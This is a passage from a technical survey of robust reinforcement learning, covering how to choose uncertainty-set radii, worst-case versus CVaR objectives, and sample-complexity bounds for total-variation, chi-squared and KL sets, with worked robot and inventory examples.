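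A robot that can't measure its full state loses more performance when it is made robust. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives similar bounds for state estimation, with observability (how well the state can be inferred from the measurements) in place of controllability. In its simulations, the trade-off was more severe when controllability and observability were both poor. The formulas are better for comparing designs than for calculating how much performance a design will lose, because in a test with a single state variable, the upper bound for estimation was several orders of magnitude above the true value.

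### The case against worst-case objectives

Gravity and friction are not adversarial, so a policy that prepares for the worst combination of errors may prepare for something that never happens. Xu and Mannor list several related complaints. The robust policy may be mediocre everywhere in the uncertainty set. Its quality depends heavily on the shape of the set, which designers often pick ad hoc. The worst-case objective also gives no extra weight to the nominal model, even though that model is often close to the truth.

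The best argument for some pessimism is that it corrects for a bias in training. Training exploits the simulator's errors, so the errors a policy meets are worse than average even though the real environment is not adversarial. Worst-case analysis also requires only a set of plausible environments, whereas any average requires probabilities for them, and engineers rarely have a sound basis for those.

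Neither reply justifies a large radius. Several objectives fall between the average and the worst case. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of cases. The cases can be episodes in one environment or, as here, different environments.

Suppose ten simulators are equally plausible. Action A succeeds with probability 0.95 in eight of them, 0.75 in the ninth and 0.65 in the tenth, so the average is again 0.9. Action B is worth 7.5 in all ten.

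| Objective | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the simulators | 9.0 | 7.5 | A |
| Worst simulator | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
| Half average, half worst | 7.75 | 7.5 | A |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 7.83 | 7.5 | A |
| Return reached in at least 80% of simulators | 9.5 | 7.5 | A |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.0 | 2.0 | A |

The 80% row is a percentile criterion, which *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) offers for handling uncertain models. The criterion does not measure how bad the results are in the remaining 20% of simulators. If A always failed in the last two simulators, this row would not change, but A's 20% CVaR would drop to zero.

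Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same environment. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* uses it as an alternative to the worst-case return. In the example, B has the larger regret because it gives up 2 in each of the eight good simulators. Regret suits a user who is judged against what was achievable, but minimizing it can lead to choosing A even when the user needs a return of at least 7.

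CVaR is also a worst case over a restricted set. The average over the worst 20% equals the lowest average an adversary can produce by reweighting the simulators, if it can make each one at most five times as likely as before. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) proves a related result. Its adversary picks the worst probability distribution over models that fits the prior information, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single set. For instance, if the TV error of action A is at most 0.05 with probability 0.9 and at most 0.2 otherwise, the worst expected error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065. The guaranteed value of action A is then 8.35, compared with 7 for the full radius of 0.2.

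Another compromise is to fix the penalty λ in the KL formula and drop the radius. The objective −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] approaches the plain average as λ grows and the worst possible outcome as λ shrinks to zero. Control theorists call this risk-sensitive control. With this objective, action A has a value of 8.74 when λ = 20 and 7.53 when λ = 5, the latter just above the value of B.

The choice between an average, CVaR and a worst case depends on whether the user can defend a probability distribution over environments, and whether a rare failure is tolerable. An average or CVaR is reasonable for a warehouse robot that drops one parcel in a thousand. A worst case over a small, well-founded set of environments is easier to defend for a single expensive robot that a fall would destroy.

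### When robust training costs no nominal performance

No policy can beat the best nominal policy in the nominal environment, but robustness does not reduce performance there whenever that policy is also the robust one, as A is for every TV radius below 0.15.

In practice, training rarely finds the best nominal policy, so robust training can improve even the nominal return. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker altered their commands. With one way of limiting the attack, the robust agents matched the ordinary agent's average reward of 2.21 without attacks, and under attack they earned 2.39, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary agent. With another limit, the robust agents' average without attacks fell to 1.74. It is hard to predict before training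 whether robust training will lower the nominal return.

The strength of the attack used in training also affects the nominal return. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained simulated walking and running robots with part of each action replaced by an adversary's choice. The nominal return stayed about the same when the adversary's share was 1%, but dropped sharply on some tasks at 20%. Between these values, the return generally fell as the share increased, but not steadily, so a coarse sweep can miss a good setting.

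The benefits of robustness can also outweigh its drawbacks when the model is only an approximation. Engineers sometimes merge similar states to make a problem small enough to solve. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian (2014) treat the differences between merged states as uncertainty and solve a robust MDP. This lowers the bound on the loss from merging by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The improvement is in a worst-case bound, so the typical gain may be much smaller.

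In Lee and colleagues' pole-balancing test, the robust controller did significantly better than the other, even though the only disturbance was a little random noise. Both controllers relied on a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, so the supposedly nominal test already contained a model error.

### Raising the radius during training

A large radius can stop a policy from learning anything, because an untrained policy facing a strong adversary gets low returns whatever it does. Satheesh and colleagues therefore start at σ = 0 and raise the radius as training proceeds. After each round, their algorithm changes σ in proportion to

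2c(σ_target − σ) − [γ/(1 − γ)] × (average λ).

The first term pulls the radius towards its target, with a strength c that the user sets. The second is how much performance the policy currently loses as robustness increases, which a small neural network estimates. The radius rises quickly while this loss is small and more slowly when the policy is performing poorly.

The radius can also settle below the target, because the two terms balance when the remaining gap is [γ/(1 − γ)] × (average λ) / 2c. With γ = 0.99, an average λ of 0.01 and c = 5, the gap would be about 0.1. Anyone who needs a guarantee at the target radius should check that the final σ reached it.

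Satheesh and colleagues used a very large KL target of 1, which would let an adversary cut action A's chance of success from 0.9 to about 0.31. Their method improved on the second-best method by an average of 24.1% across four simulated robots and three learning algorithms, and ranked first or second in 154 of 180 test settings. It also often beat the non-robust agent during training.

These results support the schedule more than the worst-case theory behind it. The tests used random noise and randomly rescaled physics, not worst cases. The fixed-radius baseline trained at the full target radius from the start, so the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller fixed radius would have done as well as the schedule. The simulator is also deterministic, and a KL set around a deterministic transition contains only that transition. The benefit therefore probably comes from side effects of the training.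 Satheesh and colleagues credit a regularizing effect that improves exploration.

### Setting the radius from target data

A schedule still needs a target, and a sweep shows only what each radius costs. Real transitions can show how large the radius has to be. Suppose the robot tries action A n times in the real environment and succeeds in a fraction p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, limits the chance that p̂ differs from the true probability by t or more to 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the radius

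σ = 0.5 × √(2 ln(40) / n).

For two outcomes, the TV distance is the difference in success probability, so a TV ball of this radius around the observed frequencies has at least a 95% chance of containing the real distribution. The results below are for observed frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Real transitions | Radius | Guaranteed value of A | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 4.7 | B |
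| 50 | 0.19 | 7.1 | B |
| 82 | 0.15 | 7.5 | Tie |
| 500 | 0.06 | 8.4 | A |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 8.8 | A |

With fewer than 82 transitions, the guarantee requires the safe action, which gives up 1.5 of nominal value. At 50 transitions, collecting another 32 could recover that 1.5, a gain that can be weighed directly against the robot time needed. Going from 500 to 5,000 transitions raises the guarantee by only 0.4 and doesn't change the chosen action.

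Using a sharper bound than Hoeffding's inequality halves the number of real trials needed here. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible case, a success rate of one half, but outcomes vary less when the rate is near 0.9. With 36 successes in 40 trials, the exact 95% interval for a binomial proportion starts at 0.763, which is already enough to rank A above B.

The definition of the uncertainty set also matters. If it allows new outcomes and B has as much data as A, A remains the better choice up to σ = 0.6, a level that requires only 6 transitions per action. The guarantees are poor, about 3.5 for A and 3.3 for B, but the uncertainty now applies to both actions.

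Larger problems need far more data. If a next state can take 100 values instead of two, the corresponding bound requires about 1,600 transitions for a radius of 0.15. If the guarantee must hold at once for a million state–action pairs with two outcomes each, the 5% chance of error must be divided among them, leaving each pair a chance of one in 20 million. ln(40) then becomes ln(40,000,000), and the requirement per pair rises less than fivefold, from 82 transitions to about 389, but the total is about 389 million. The puck-pushing arm makes eight decisions a second, so collecting that many would take about a year and a half of continuous operation, even if the arm could visit every pair equally often.

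The resulting set is also more pessimistic than the data justify, because it contains the environment in which all million estimates are too optimistic by the full radius. If the estimates come from independent samples, their errors mostly cancel. The total error of 100 equally important estimates is then typically about 10 times the error of one, but the rectangular adversary can make all 100 too optimistic by the full radius, for a total of 100 times the radius.

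### Centring the set on a simulator

The calculation above centres the set on the frequencies observed in the real environment, so the radius covers only sampling error and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. A set centred on the simulator must also cover the simulator's error, which more data does not remove. A safe radius is therefore the distance between the simulated and observed frequencies plus the radius for sampling error, by the triangle inequality.

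Suppose the simulator gives A a success probability of 0.90 and 500 real trials give 0.85. The radius around the simulator must be 0.11, which is the 0.05 gap between the two estimates plus 0.06 for sampling error. With unlimited real data, the radius would still have to be 0.05 to cover the gap.

A simulator that is too pessimistic also weakens the guarantee. If the 500 trials gave a success rate of 0.95 instead, a set centred on the data would guarantee a success probability of 0.89. The set centred on the simulator would guarantee only 0.79, because its radius grows with the gap between the simulator and the data, even when the data are better than the simulator predicted, and so is still 0.11 as before. When there are enough real data for a state and action, it's better to centre the set on those data.

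Most states and actions usually have no real data, so the uncertainty set there can only be centred on the simulator. The user must then assume that the simulator's error there resembles its error where data exist. Some structure has to support that assumption, and that structure can also greatly reduce the amount of real data needed.

**Shared physical parameters** help the most. If one unknown friction coefficient governs every push, each push gives information about all the others. In the extreme case, where the same unknown probability decides the outcome of all million pairs, 82 transitions are enough instead of 389 million. With several parameters, the requirement depends mainly on their number and on how clearly the data reveal them. The saving depends on the equations being accurate, though. If the real table has a worn patch that the simulator can't represent, a narrow interval for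 the friction coefficient gives false confidence. The set of plausible coefficients also links different states, so a solver that needs a rectangular set will enlarge it and lose part of the saving.

Assuming **smoothness** requires less knowledge of the physics. Pushing a puck from two points a millimetre apart usually has nearly the same effect, so the learner can pool the data. Suppose the million pairs fall into 1,000 patches, and success probabilities within a patch differ by at most 0.02. Allowing 0.02 of the radius for these differences leaves 0.13 for sampling error. Each patch then needs 314 transitions, or 314,000 in total, which the arm could collect in about 11 hours. The assumption fails at contacts and edges, where a millimetre can make the difference between the puck staying on the table and falling off. The patches there have to be much smaller or the radius larger, so one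 value of σ for the whole state space is rarely the best choice.

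## How many simulator samples a robust policy needs

Real transitions help determine how large the uncertainty set should be, but most of the training data still come from the simulator. Chen and colleagues point out that robust training collects these data in the same way as ordinary training, with N draws of the next state for every state and action. An ordinary learner must find a policy whose nominal value is within ε of the best possible, while a robust learner must meet the same standard for robust value. Although the robust learner prepares for many environments instead of one, it can need fewer samples than the ordinary learner or vastly more, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set.

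### The baseline for ordinary reinforcement learning

With S states, A actions and a generative model, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a total of about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. A simple algorithm succeeds with about this many on every problem: it estimates the kernel from observed frequencies and then plans as if the estimate were exact. On the hardest problems, no algorithm succeeds with many fewer.

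The total number of samples grows with SA, although the transition kernel has S²A entries, because planning only requires the average value of the next state after each action. This average can be accurate even when most of the individual transition probabilities are not.

The cube comes from how errors build up. Let R be the range of the values, meaning the gap between the best and the worst state. The average for one state and action has an error of at most about R/√N, and errors accumulate over 1/(1−γ) steps. Since R can be as large as 1/(1−γ), simple multiplication gives a total error of 1/((1−γ)²√N), and hence a fourth power in the sample count. That is too pessimistic, because the outcome can't be as uncertain as possible at every step of an episode. The uncertainties of the single steps have to add up to the uncertainty of the whole return. Shi and colleagues use this fact to show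 that the required number of samples per state–action pair is about

N ≈ R / ((1−γ)²ε²).

Setting R to 1/(1−γ) gives the baseline.

With γ = 0.99, the baseline is 10⁶/ε² samples per pair. Returns can reach 100, so an error of ε = 1 is 1% of the maximum, and reaching it takes about a million samples per pair. Suppose an engineer rounds the positions in the puck task to 10,000 states and allows eight push directions, which makes 80,000 pairs. A simulator that produces a million transitions a second would need about 22 hours to generate the samples.

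### Total variation: a narrower range of values

For TV sets, Shi and colleagues prove that the requirement is

SA / ((1−γ)²ε²) × (the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/σ),

and that no algorithm can do much better. This is never more than the baseline. The two are equal when σ is below 1−γ, and above that the robust requirement falls as σ grows. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the factor multiplying SA/ε² drops from 10⁶ to 10⁵, and the puck simulation from 22 hours to just over two.

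The saving comes from R. From any state, the adversary can send the next step to the worst state with probability σ. Rewards are at most 1, so the highest robust value satisfies

V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1−σ)V_max + σV_min].

Subtracting V_min from both sides and rearranging gives R ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)), which is 9.2 in this example instead of 100. The bound is exact for the earlier puck, which earns 1 per step until it leaves the table. Its value drops from 100 to 9.2 at this radius. The learner needs fewer samples only because it has become more pessimistic. It assumes the adversary will probably ruin the episode soon, so good states are worth less and errors about the distant future matter less.

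Three conditions limit the practical value of this result. The first is that ε is in units of reward. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but more than 10% of a range of 9.2. For an error of 1% of the range in both cases, robust training at σ = 0.1 needs about 10⁷ samples per pair and ordinary training about 10⁶, so robust training goes from needing fewer samples to needing ten times as many.

The argument also assumes that the adversary can reach the worst state from every other state. This assumption fails if the TV set excludes outcomes that never occur in the simulator. In that case, if the puck never falls in the simulator, R does not shrink at all.

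The last condition is that σ must be the same for every state and action, whereas a designer with uneven data would want it to vary. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, allow each pair its own radius, up to a maximum of σ. They study tasks without discounting, such as sorting parcels all day, where the goal is a high average reward per step. The place of the effective horizon is taken here by the span, which measures how much total reward a good starting state is worth compared with a bad one. Ordinary learning needs about SA × H₀/ε² samples, where H₀ is the span in the nominal environment. If H_σ is the span in the robust problem, robust learning needs

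SA/ε² × [min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²].

The second term disappears when ε is larger than about σH₀, because the best robust average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal one, so an ordinary policy is already good enough. When ε is smaller, the term can be large. If both spans are 50 and σ is 0.1, the bracket equals 300, six times the ordinary requirement. This can happen when the adversary is strong in a few places and weak elsewhere, but not when all radii equal σ, since by the argument used to bound R, H_σ is then below 1/σ, which is 10 here.

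### Chi-squared: rare outcomes gain weight

A chi-squared adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome from p to at most p + √(σp(1−p)). With σ = 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, or roughly a hundred times higher. It can't add probability to an outcome that never occurred in the samples, so observing a rare outcome once can greatly change the estimated worst case.

Suppose the simulated puck falls off the table with probability 0.0001 per step and otherwise earns a reward of 1, with discount factor γ = 0.99. The learner draws 10,000 transitions and estimates the puck's value from the observed frequency of falls.

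| Falls observed | Chance of this | Ordinary value | TV value, σ = 0.1 | Chi-squared value, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 | 9.17 | 100 |
| 1 (the true rate) | 37% | 99.0 | 9.17 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 18% | 98.1 | 9.16 | 41.3 |

When the count of falls is off by one, the ordinary estimate is off by about 1. The TV estimate barely changes, because the adversary adds 0.1 to the estimated probability of falling regardless of its value. The chi-squared estimate is twice the correct value if the learner sees no falls, which is as likely as seeing one.

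Chen and colleagues explain the contrast between total variation (TV) and chi-squared uncertainty sets geometrically. A TV set has nearly the same shape wherever its centre is, so a small error in the centre moves the set without deforming it. The shape of a chi-squared set depends on the probabilities at its centre, and a single Bellman update can multiply an error in the centre several times.

The latest bounds, from their monograph of November 2026, put the chi-squared requirement between the baseline multiplied by

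1 + σ/(1−γ)

and the baseline multiplied by

1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1−γ).

The two bounds agree at σ = 1. For γ = 0.99, they give a factor of about 10⁸ there, which is a hundred times the baseline and a thousand times the TV figure at σ = 0.1. With that factor, the puck simulation would take about three months. The bounds also agree for σ above 1 and for σ below (1−γ)². Between (1−γ)² and 1, they differ by at most a factor of √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 for γ = 0.99.

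These results settle a question that Shi and colleagues left open in 2024. Their lower bound rose and fell with the radius σ, and at σ = 10 it was below the ordinary requirement, so chi-squared robustness might have saved samples at some radii. The newer lower bound is never below that requirement, which rules out such savings.

### Kullback–Leibler: the rarest outcome sets the price

A KL adversary can raise the probability of a rare outcome even more, for example from 0.0001 to about 0.16 at σ = 1. The sample requirement therefore depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. A learner needs about 1/p_min draws to see an outcome that rare once.

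Early bounds for KL sets contained the factor e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later work removed it, but the bounds still didn't fall to the baseline as σ went to zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The November 2026 bounds of Wang and colleagues do. For σ between 1 and log(1/p_min), they prove that

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × [1/p_min + e^σ/(1−γ)]

samples are enough, and that the bracket can't be smaller than the larger of σe^σ/(1−γ) and σ²(1−γ)/p_min. With γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and p_min = 0.05, the upper and lower factors are 2.9 × 10⁸ and 2.7 × 10⁸. With p_min = 10⁻⁶ they are 10¹² and 10¹⁰.

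Leaving out logarithms, the upper and lower bounds meet in three regimes:

- When σ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min, the requirement equals the baseline, so a very small KL radius adds nothing to the sample count.
- When σ is large but below log(1/p_min), the requirement is about SA × e^σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²). "Large" means above 1 if p_min is at least 1−γ, and above 1 + log((1−γ)/p_min) if it is smaller.
- When σ is at least log(1/p_min), the requirement is about SA/p_min.

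Elsewhere, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples differ by at most a factor of 10 for γ = 0.99 if p_min is at least 0.01, but with p_min = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.01 the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one. A simulator that adds fine-grained sensor or motor noise can easily have a p_min that small, so the theory does not yet give a useful estimate for such simulators at moderate radii.

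Wang and colleagues show that in the third regime, where the worst possible next state becomes certain, training becomes a worst-path problem, in which the agent maximizes the lowest return that any possible sequence of events could produce. The number of samples needed no longer depends on the accuracy ε, because the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. For the 80,000 pairs of the puck task and p_min = 0.05, about 340 draws per pair would reveal every possible next state with 95% confidence. The sample requirement is therefore much smaller in this regime, but the objective is useless for most purposes because the policy treats a fall with probability 0.05 as if it were certain.

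### Comparing sets of equal strength

The radius σ has different units in each kind of set, so a fair comparison uses, for each kind, the radius that cuts action A's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.75 in the earlier two-action example. For γ = 0.99, the bounds give these orders of magnitude.

| Training objective | Radius | Samples per pair, multiplied by ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 10⁶ |
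| TV | 0.15 | 7 × 10⁴ |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁷ to 5 × 10⁷ |
| KL, with p_min = 0.1 | 0.092 | 1 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10⁷ |

The chi-squared and KL sets need at least a hundred times as many samples as the TV set for the same effect on action A. In July 2025, Chi and colleagues still listed tight bounds for sets other than TV as an open question. The ranges in the last two rows show how much of that question is still unresolved at these radii.

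These requirements are for the hardest problem of a given size, and a typical problem may need far fewer samples. They are still a reason to prefer TV when the designer has no strong view about the shape of the error. If the designer believes, for instance, that the simulator includes every possible outcome and only gets the frequencies wrong, a chi-squared or KL set describes the error better. The extra samples it needs are often easy to generate in simulation.

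### Learning without storing a model

The bounds so far are for model-based methods, which estimate the kernel and then plan. Storing the kernel as a full table takes S²A numbers, or 800 million for the puck task. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, stores only the 80,000 values Q(s, a) and adjusts one of them after each transition.

Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state. This fails for a robust objective because the observed state comes from the nominal kernel, while the robust update requires one from the worst-case kernel. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) solves this problem for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets by sometimes replacing the observed state.

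The worst-case TV kernel moves probability σ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. For each state and action, the algorithm finds a value threshold that cuts off the top σ of the probability. It replaces an observed next state above the threshold with the worst state and keeps one below it. It replaces a state at the threshold at random, just often enough that the total probability replaced is σ. For action A with σ = 0.15, the good outcome has probability 0.9 and is exactly at the threshold, so the algorithm replaces it one time in six. Success then has probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, which equals the worst-case probability of 0.9 − 0.15.

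The thresholds depend on the values, which keep changing during training. Jiao and Li therefore divide training into stages. In each stage, the algorithm estimates thresholds for one frozen set of values and updates Q using an older set whose thresholds it has already estimated. Storing the thresholds and replacement probabilities requires only a few more numbers per state-action pair.

With a generative model, the method needs about

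SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × (the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/σ)

samples, which is 1/(1−γ) times the model-based requirement. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 the factor is 10⁷, against 10⁵ for the model-based method and 10⁸ for ordinary Q-learning. Earlier work proved that ordinary Q-learning can't avoid the extra 1/(1−γ), and Jiao and Li expect the same to hold for the robust version, though they have no proof. The method also works on one continuous run of the simulator, where the requirement depends on how often the run visits its rarest state–action pair.

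A hundredfold increase in samples is a lot to accept for saving memory, and a model-based learner can often save most of that memory by storing only the transitions that occur. Robust Q-learning makes more sense when each action can lead to very many different states, or when the simulator can't restart from an arbitrary state.

### What the sample counts leave out

The formulas are more reliable for estimating how the number of samples needed changes with γ, σ and ε than for estimating the number itself. Shi and colleagues' upper bound for TV uncertainty sets contains an unspecified constant, and the constant in their lower bound is about 0.00001. The running times given above for the puck simulation could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, though the ratios between them are more reliable.

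The theorems also require a finite number of states, but a robot's state is continuous and has to be divided into grid cells. Halving the cell width in all four coordinates of the puck task multiplies the number of states, S, by 16. Many physics simulators are deterministic, however, so one sample per state-action pair is enough and the formulas greatly overstate the requirement.

All the theorems count samples from the nominal environment. If that is a simulator, samples are easy to generate. The limits are more serious if the designer has centred the set on the real environment, because every sample is then a real transition. At σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the 80,000 pairs of the puck task would need 8 billion real pushes, which would take the arm about 32 years at eight a second.

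The theorems also assume that the shape and radius of the set are given, and they provide no way to test whether the real environment lies inside it. Suppose the designer chooses a TV radius of 0.1 for the puck that earns 1 per step, and the real puck falls with probability 0.2 per step because the table is slightly tilted. With enough simulated samples, the algorithm computes the robust value of 9.2 almost exactly, but the real return is only 4.8.

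## When the training data never show the states that matter

The sample counts in the last section assume a generative model, but many simulators only run whole episodes from a fixed start, so the learner sees only the states that its own actions lead to. It may reach other states in deployment. If the simulated puck always stops near the centre of the table, the policy never learns to recover it from a corner, but on a more slippery real table the puck may end up in a corner in one episode out of ten. Lu and colleagues call this problem support shift, because the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. They also use the term for states that training can reach but almost never does.

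### A two-state example that more training cannot solve

Lu and colleagues use an environment with two states, one good and one bad, to show how bad the problem can get. An episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In the training environment, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. The uncertainty set is a TV ball of radius σ that allows transitions impossible in the training environment.

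Let σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Under the worst kernel, the good state leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, and the two actions in the bad state succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. A policy's robust value is 2.79 if it takes the better action in the bad state and 2.75 if it takes the worse one. Training never reaches the bad state, so both versions produce identical data and the learner can only guess which action is better. However it guesses, in at least one version it picks the worse action at least half the time and loses an average of at least 0.02 per episode.

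Robust regret is the sum of these losses over K episodes:

Σ over k of [V* − V(πₖ)],

where V* is the best possible robust value and V(πₖ) is the robust value of the policy used in episode k. If a learner keeps improving, its regret grows more slowly than K, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In this example the regret is at least 20 after 1,000 episodes and at least 20,000 after a million. Lu and colleagues also construct a longer version, in which a wrong choice costs reward over many steps, and there every learner has regret of order σHK on some instance. The training curve gives no warning, because the learner earns the maximum reward of 3 in every training episode.

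Making the bad state barely reachable doesn't help much. If the good state led to the bad state with probability 2^(−H), then for H = 20 the learner would see it about once in a million steps. A generative model solves this problem because the learner can sample the bad state directly, and a few dozen samples are enough to identify the better action.

### Assuming that the worst state is worth nothing

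Lu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero, which they call the vanishing minimal value assumption. Rewards are never negative, so an agent in a state with this value collects no reward for the rest of the episode under the worst kernel, whatever its policy.

The simplest case is a fail state, which has no reward and no exit. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that falls and can't get up. Another example is a puck that has left the table. Many tasks that give a reward only at a goal also qualify, if there is at least one state from which the adversary can stop the agent from reaching the goal. The two-state example doesn't qualify, because an agent in the bad state can still recover.

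The assumption helps because it makes the adversary predictable. An adversary that can move σ of the probability anywhere moves it to the zero-value state, since no state is worse, and takes it from the most valuable outcomes. The learner doesn't need to visit the zero-value state to know what it is worth, and all the remaining outcomes are ones that training produces. The worst-case average of the next value is therefore

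(1 − σ) × (average over the worst 1 − σ of the training outcomes).

The second factor is the CVaR from the section on choosing a radius. For action A with σ = 0.15, the worst 85% of outcomes consist of 0.75 probability of success and 0.10 probability of failure, so their average is 8.82. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 7.5, as before.

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) proves a related fact for two-player games. If failure is already a possible outcome in training, the adversary can move any probability it has placed on new outcomes to failure without leaving the TV ball or raising the value.

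The assumption also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the two-state environment gains a third state, "broken", with no reward and no exit. The adversary now sends the agent there instead of to the bad state, and the best guarantee falls from 2.79 to 2.71. Both actions in the bad state give the same robust value, so training no longer has to determine which is better. The guarantee of 2.71 still holds if the real environment leads to the bad state, but the policy may then choose the worse action, because its objective did not reward learning how to recover. The assumption therefore suits machines whose failures are permanent better than those that can recover from most surprises.

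Under this assumption, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues can learn from ordinary episodes. Before each episode, it estimates the training kernel from the transitions recorded so far. It then runs robust value iteration backwards from the last step, which computes values under the worst-case mismatch between training and deployment. During this step, it gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks with more visits, to encourage actions it has rarely tried. Finally, it runs the policy with the highest resulting values and records the new transitions.

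The regret of this algorithm grows with √K, and it finds a policy within ε of the best robust value after about

H²SA/ε² × (the smaller of H and 1/σ)

episodes. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, that is 10⁵ × SA/ε² episodes. The generative-model bound for γ = 0.99 gave the same number of single transitions, so learning from episodes takes 100 times as many steps. The extra factor is the usual cost of letting the kernel differ from one step of the episode to the next. The bound applies only when ε is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and 1/(σH).

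### A shop that reorders stock

Lu and colleagues apply their result to a shop that sells a single product. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for back-orders. In each period the shop chooses how much to order, demand arrives, and the shop pays for ordering, storage and back-orders. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the period's cost to the maximum cost. If the backlog exceeds a limit B, the shop enters a fail state and receives zero reward for the remaining periods.

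The shop trains on demand from a model or from past sales, and real demand may differ from this by up to σ in TV. Each level of demand leads to exactly one new stock level, so the transition kernel also changes by at most σ. If the shop can store I units and order up to Q at a time, it needs about

H²(I + B)Q/ε² × (the smaller of H and 1/σ)

episodes. The largest possible demand doesn't appear in the formula, because every demand that exceeds the backlog limit leads to the same fail state.

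The fail state is a modelling choice, since a real shop with a long backlog can usually restock. The TV ball around the transition kernel also lets the adversary do more than shift demand. Suppose the shop stores up to 100 units, allows a backlog of 20 and never faces a demand above 30. No change in demand within that limit can make a full shop fail in one period, but the TV ball lets the adversary cause such a failure with probability σ. At σ = 0.05, the adversary can cut the chance of lasting 30 periods to 21%, however much stock the shop holds.

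A simpler solution works if demand doesn't depend on the stock level or the order. The shop can estimate a single demand distribution from all its data and use it to calculate what would happen at any stock level, including those it has never had. Knowing the structure of the problem can remove support shift without any assumption about failure.

### Limiting how far the worst case strays from training

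He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the zero-value assumption with a limit on the mismatch. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst kernel by its probability in training. The largest of these ratios, C, is the supremal visitation ratio, and they assume it isn't exponentially large. For TV sets, their algorithm ORBIT needs about C × S³AH⁴/ε² episodes. They also prove that on some problems every learner's regret grows at least as fast as √(CK), so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on C.

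The paper's smallest experiment shows the effect of a high ratio. The first step leads to a risky state with probability β, and otherwise to a safe path worth 0.5. In the risky state, one of ten actions earns a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine earns it with probability 1/2. With a TV radius of 1/3, the worst kernel reaches the risky state with probability β + 1/3, and C is 3 + 1/β.

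With β = 0.01, for example, C is 103. In 1,000 training episodes, the agent reaches the risky state about ten times, or about once per action, far too few to identify the best action. Under the worst kernel, it reaches that state in 34% of episodes, so a wrong choice there lowers the robust value from 0.50 to 0.39. When He and colleagues reduced β but kept the number of episodes at 1,000, the learned policies fell further behind the best policy.

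He and colleagues also tested ORBIT on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. During 1,000 training episodes, 10% of moves veered sideways. In the tests, up to 30% of moves went in the opposite direction to the agent's choice. The robust policies did better than the ordinary one in most settings. But a hole gives no reward and has no exit, so Frozen Lake satisfies the zero-value assumption, and the experiment doesn't show how well ORBIT works where that assumption fails.

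### Can chi-squared and KL sets avoid the problem?

Chi-squared and KL sets exclude outcomes that never occur in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that rarely visited states are therefore not a problem for these sets. In the conference version, *ORVIT* (2026), they give bounds that require neither a fail state nor a limit on C. For chi-squared sets, the bound is about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² transitions. For KL sets, they assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, and the bound contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when H is 10.

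A simple example conflicts with the chi-squared bound. An agent faces up to 20 fair coin flips. Heads leads to a safe state worth 1, and tails leads to the next flip. After 20 tails, the agent must choose between two doors, one worth 0.5 and the other worth nothing. Training reaches the doors about once in a million episodes. With σ = 1, a chi-squared adversary can make every flip come up tails, so under the worst kernel every episode reaches the doors. The robust value therefore depends entirely on which door the agent chooses, a choice it has almost never faced in training.

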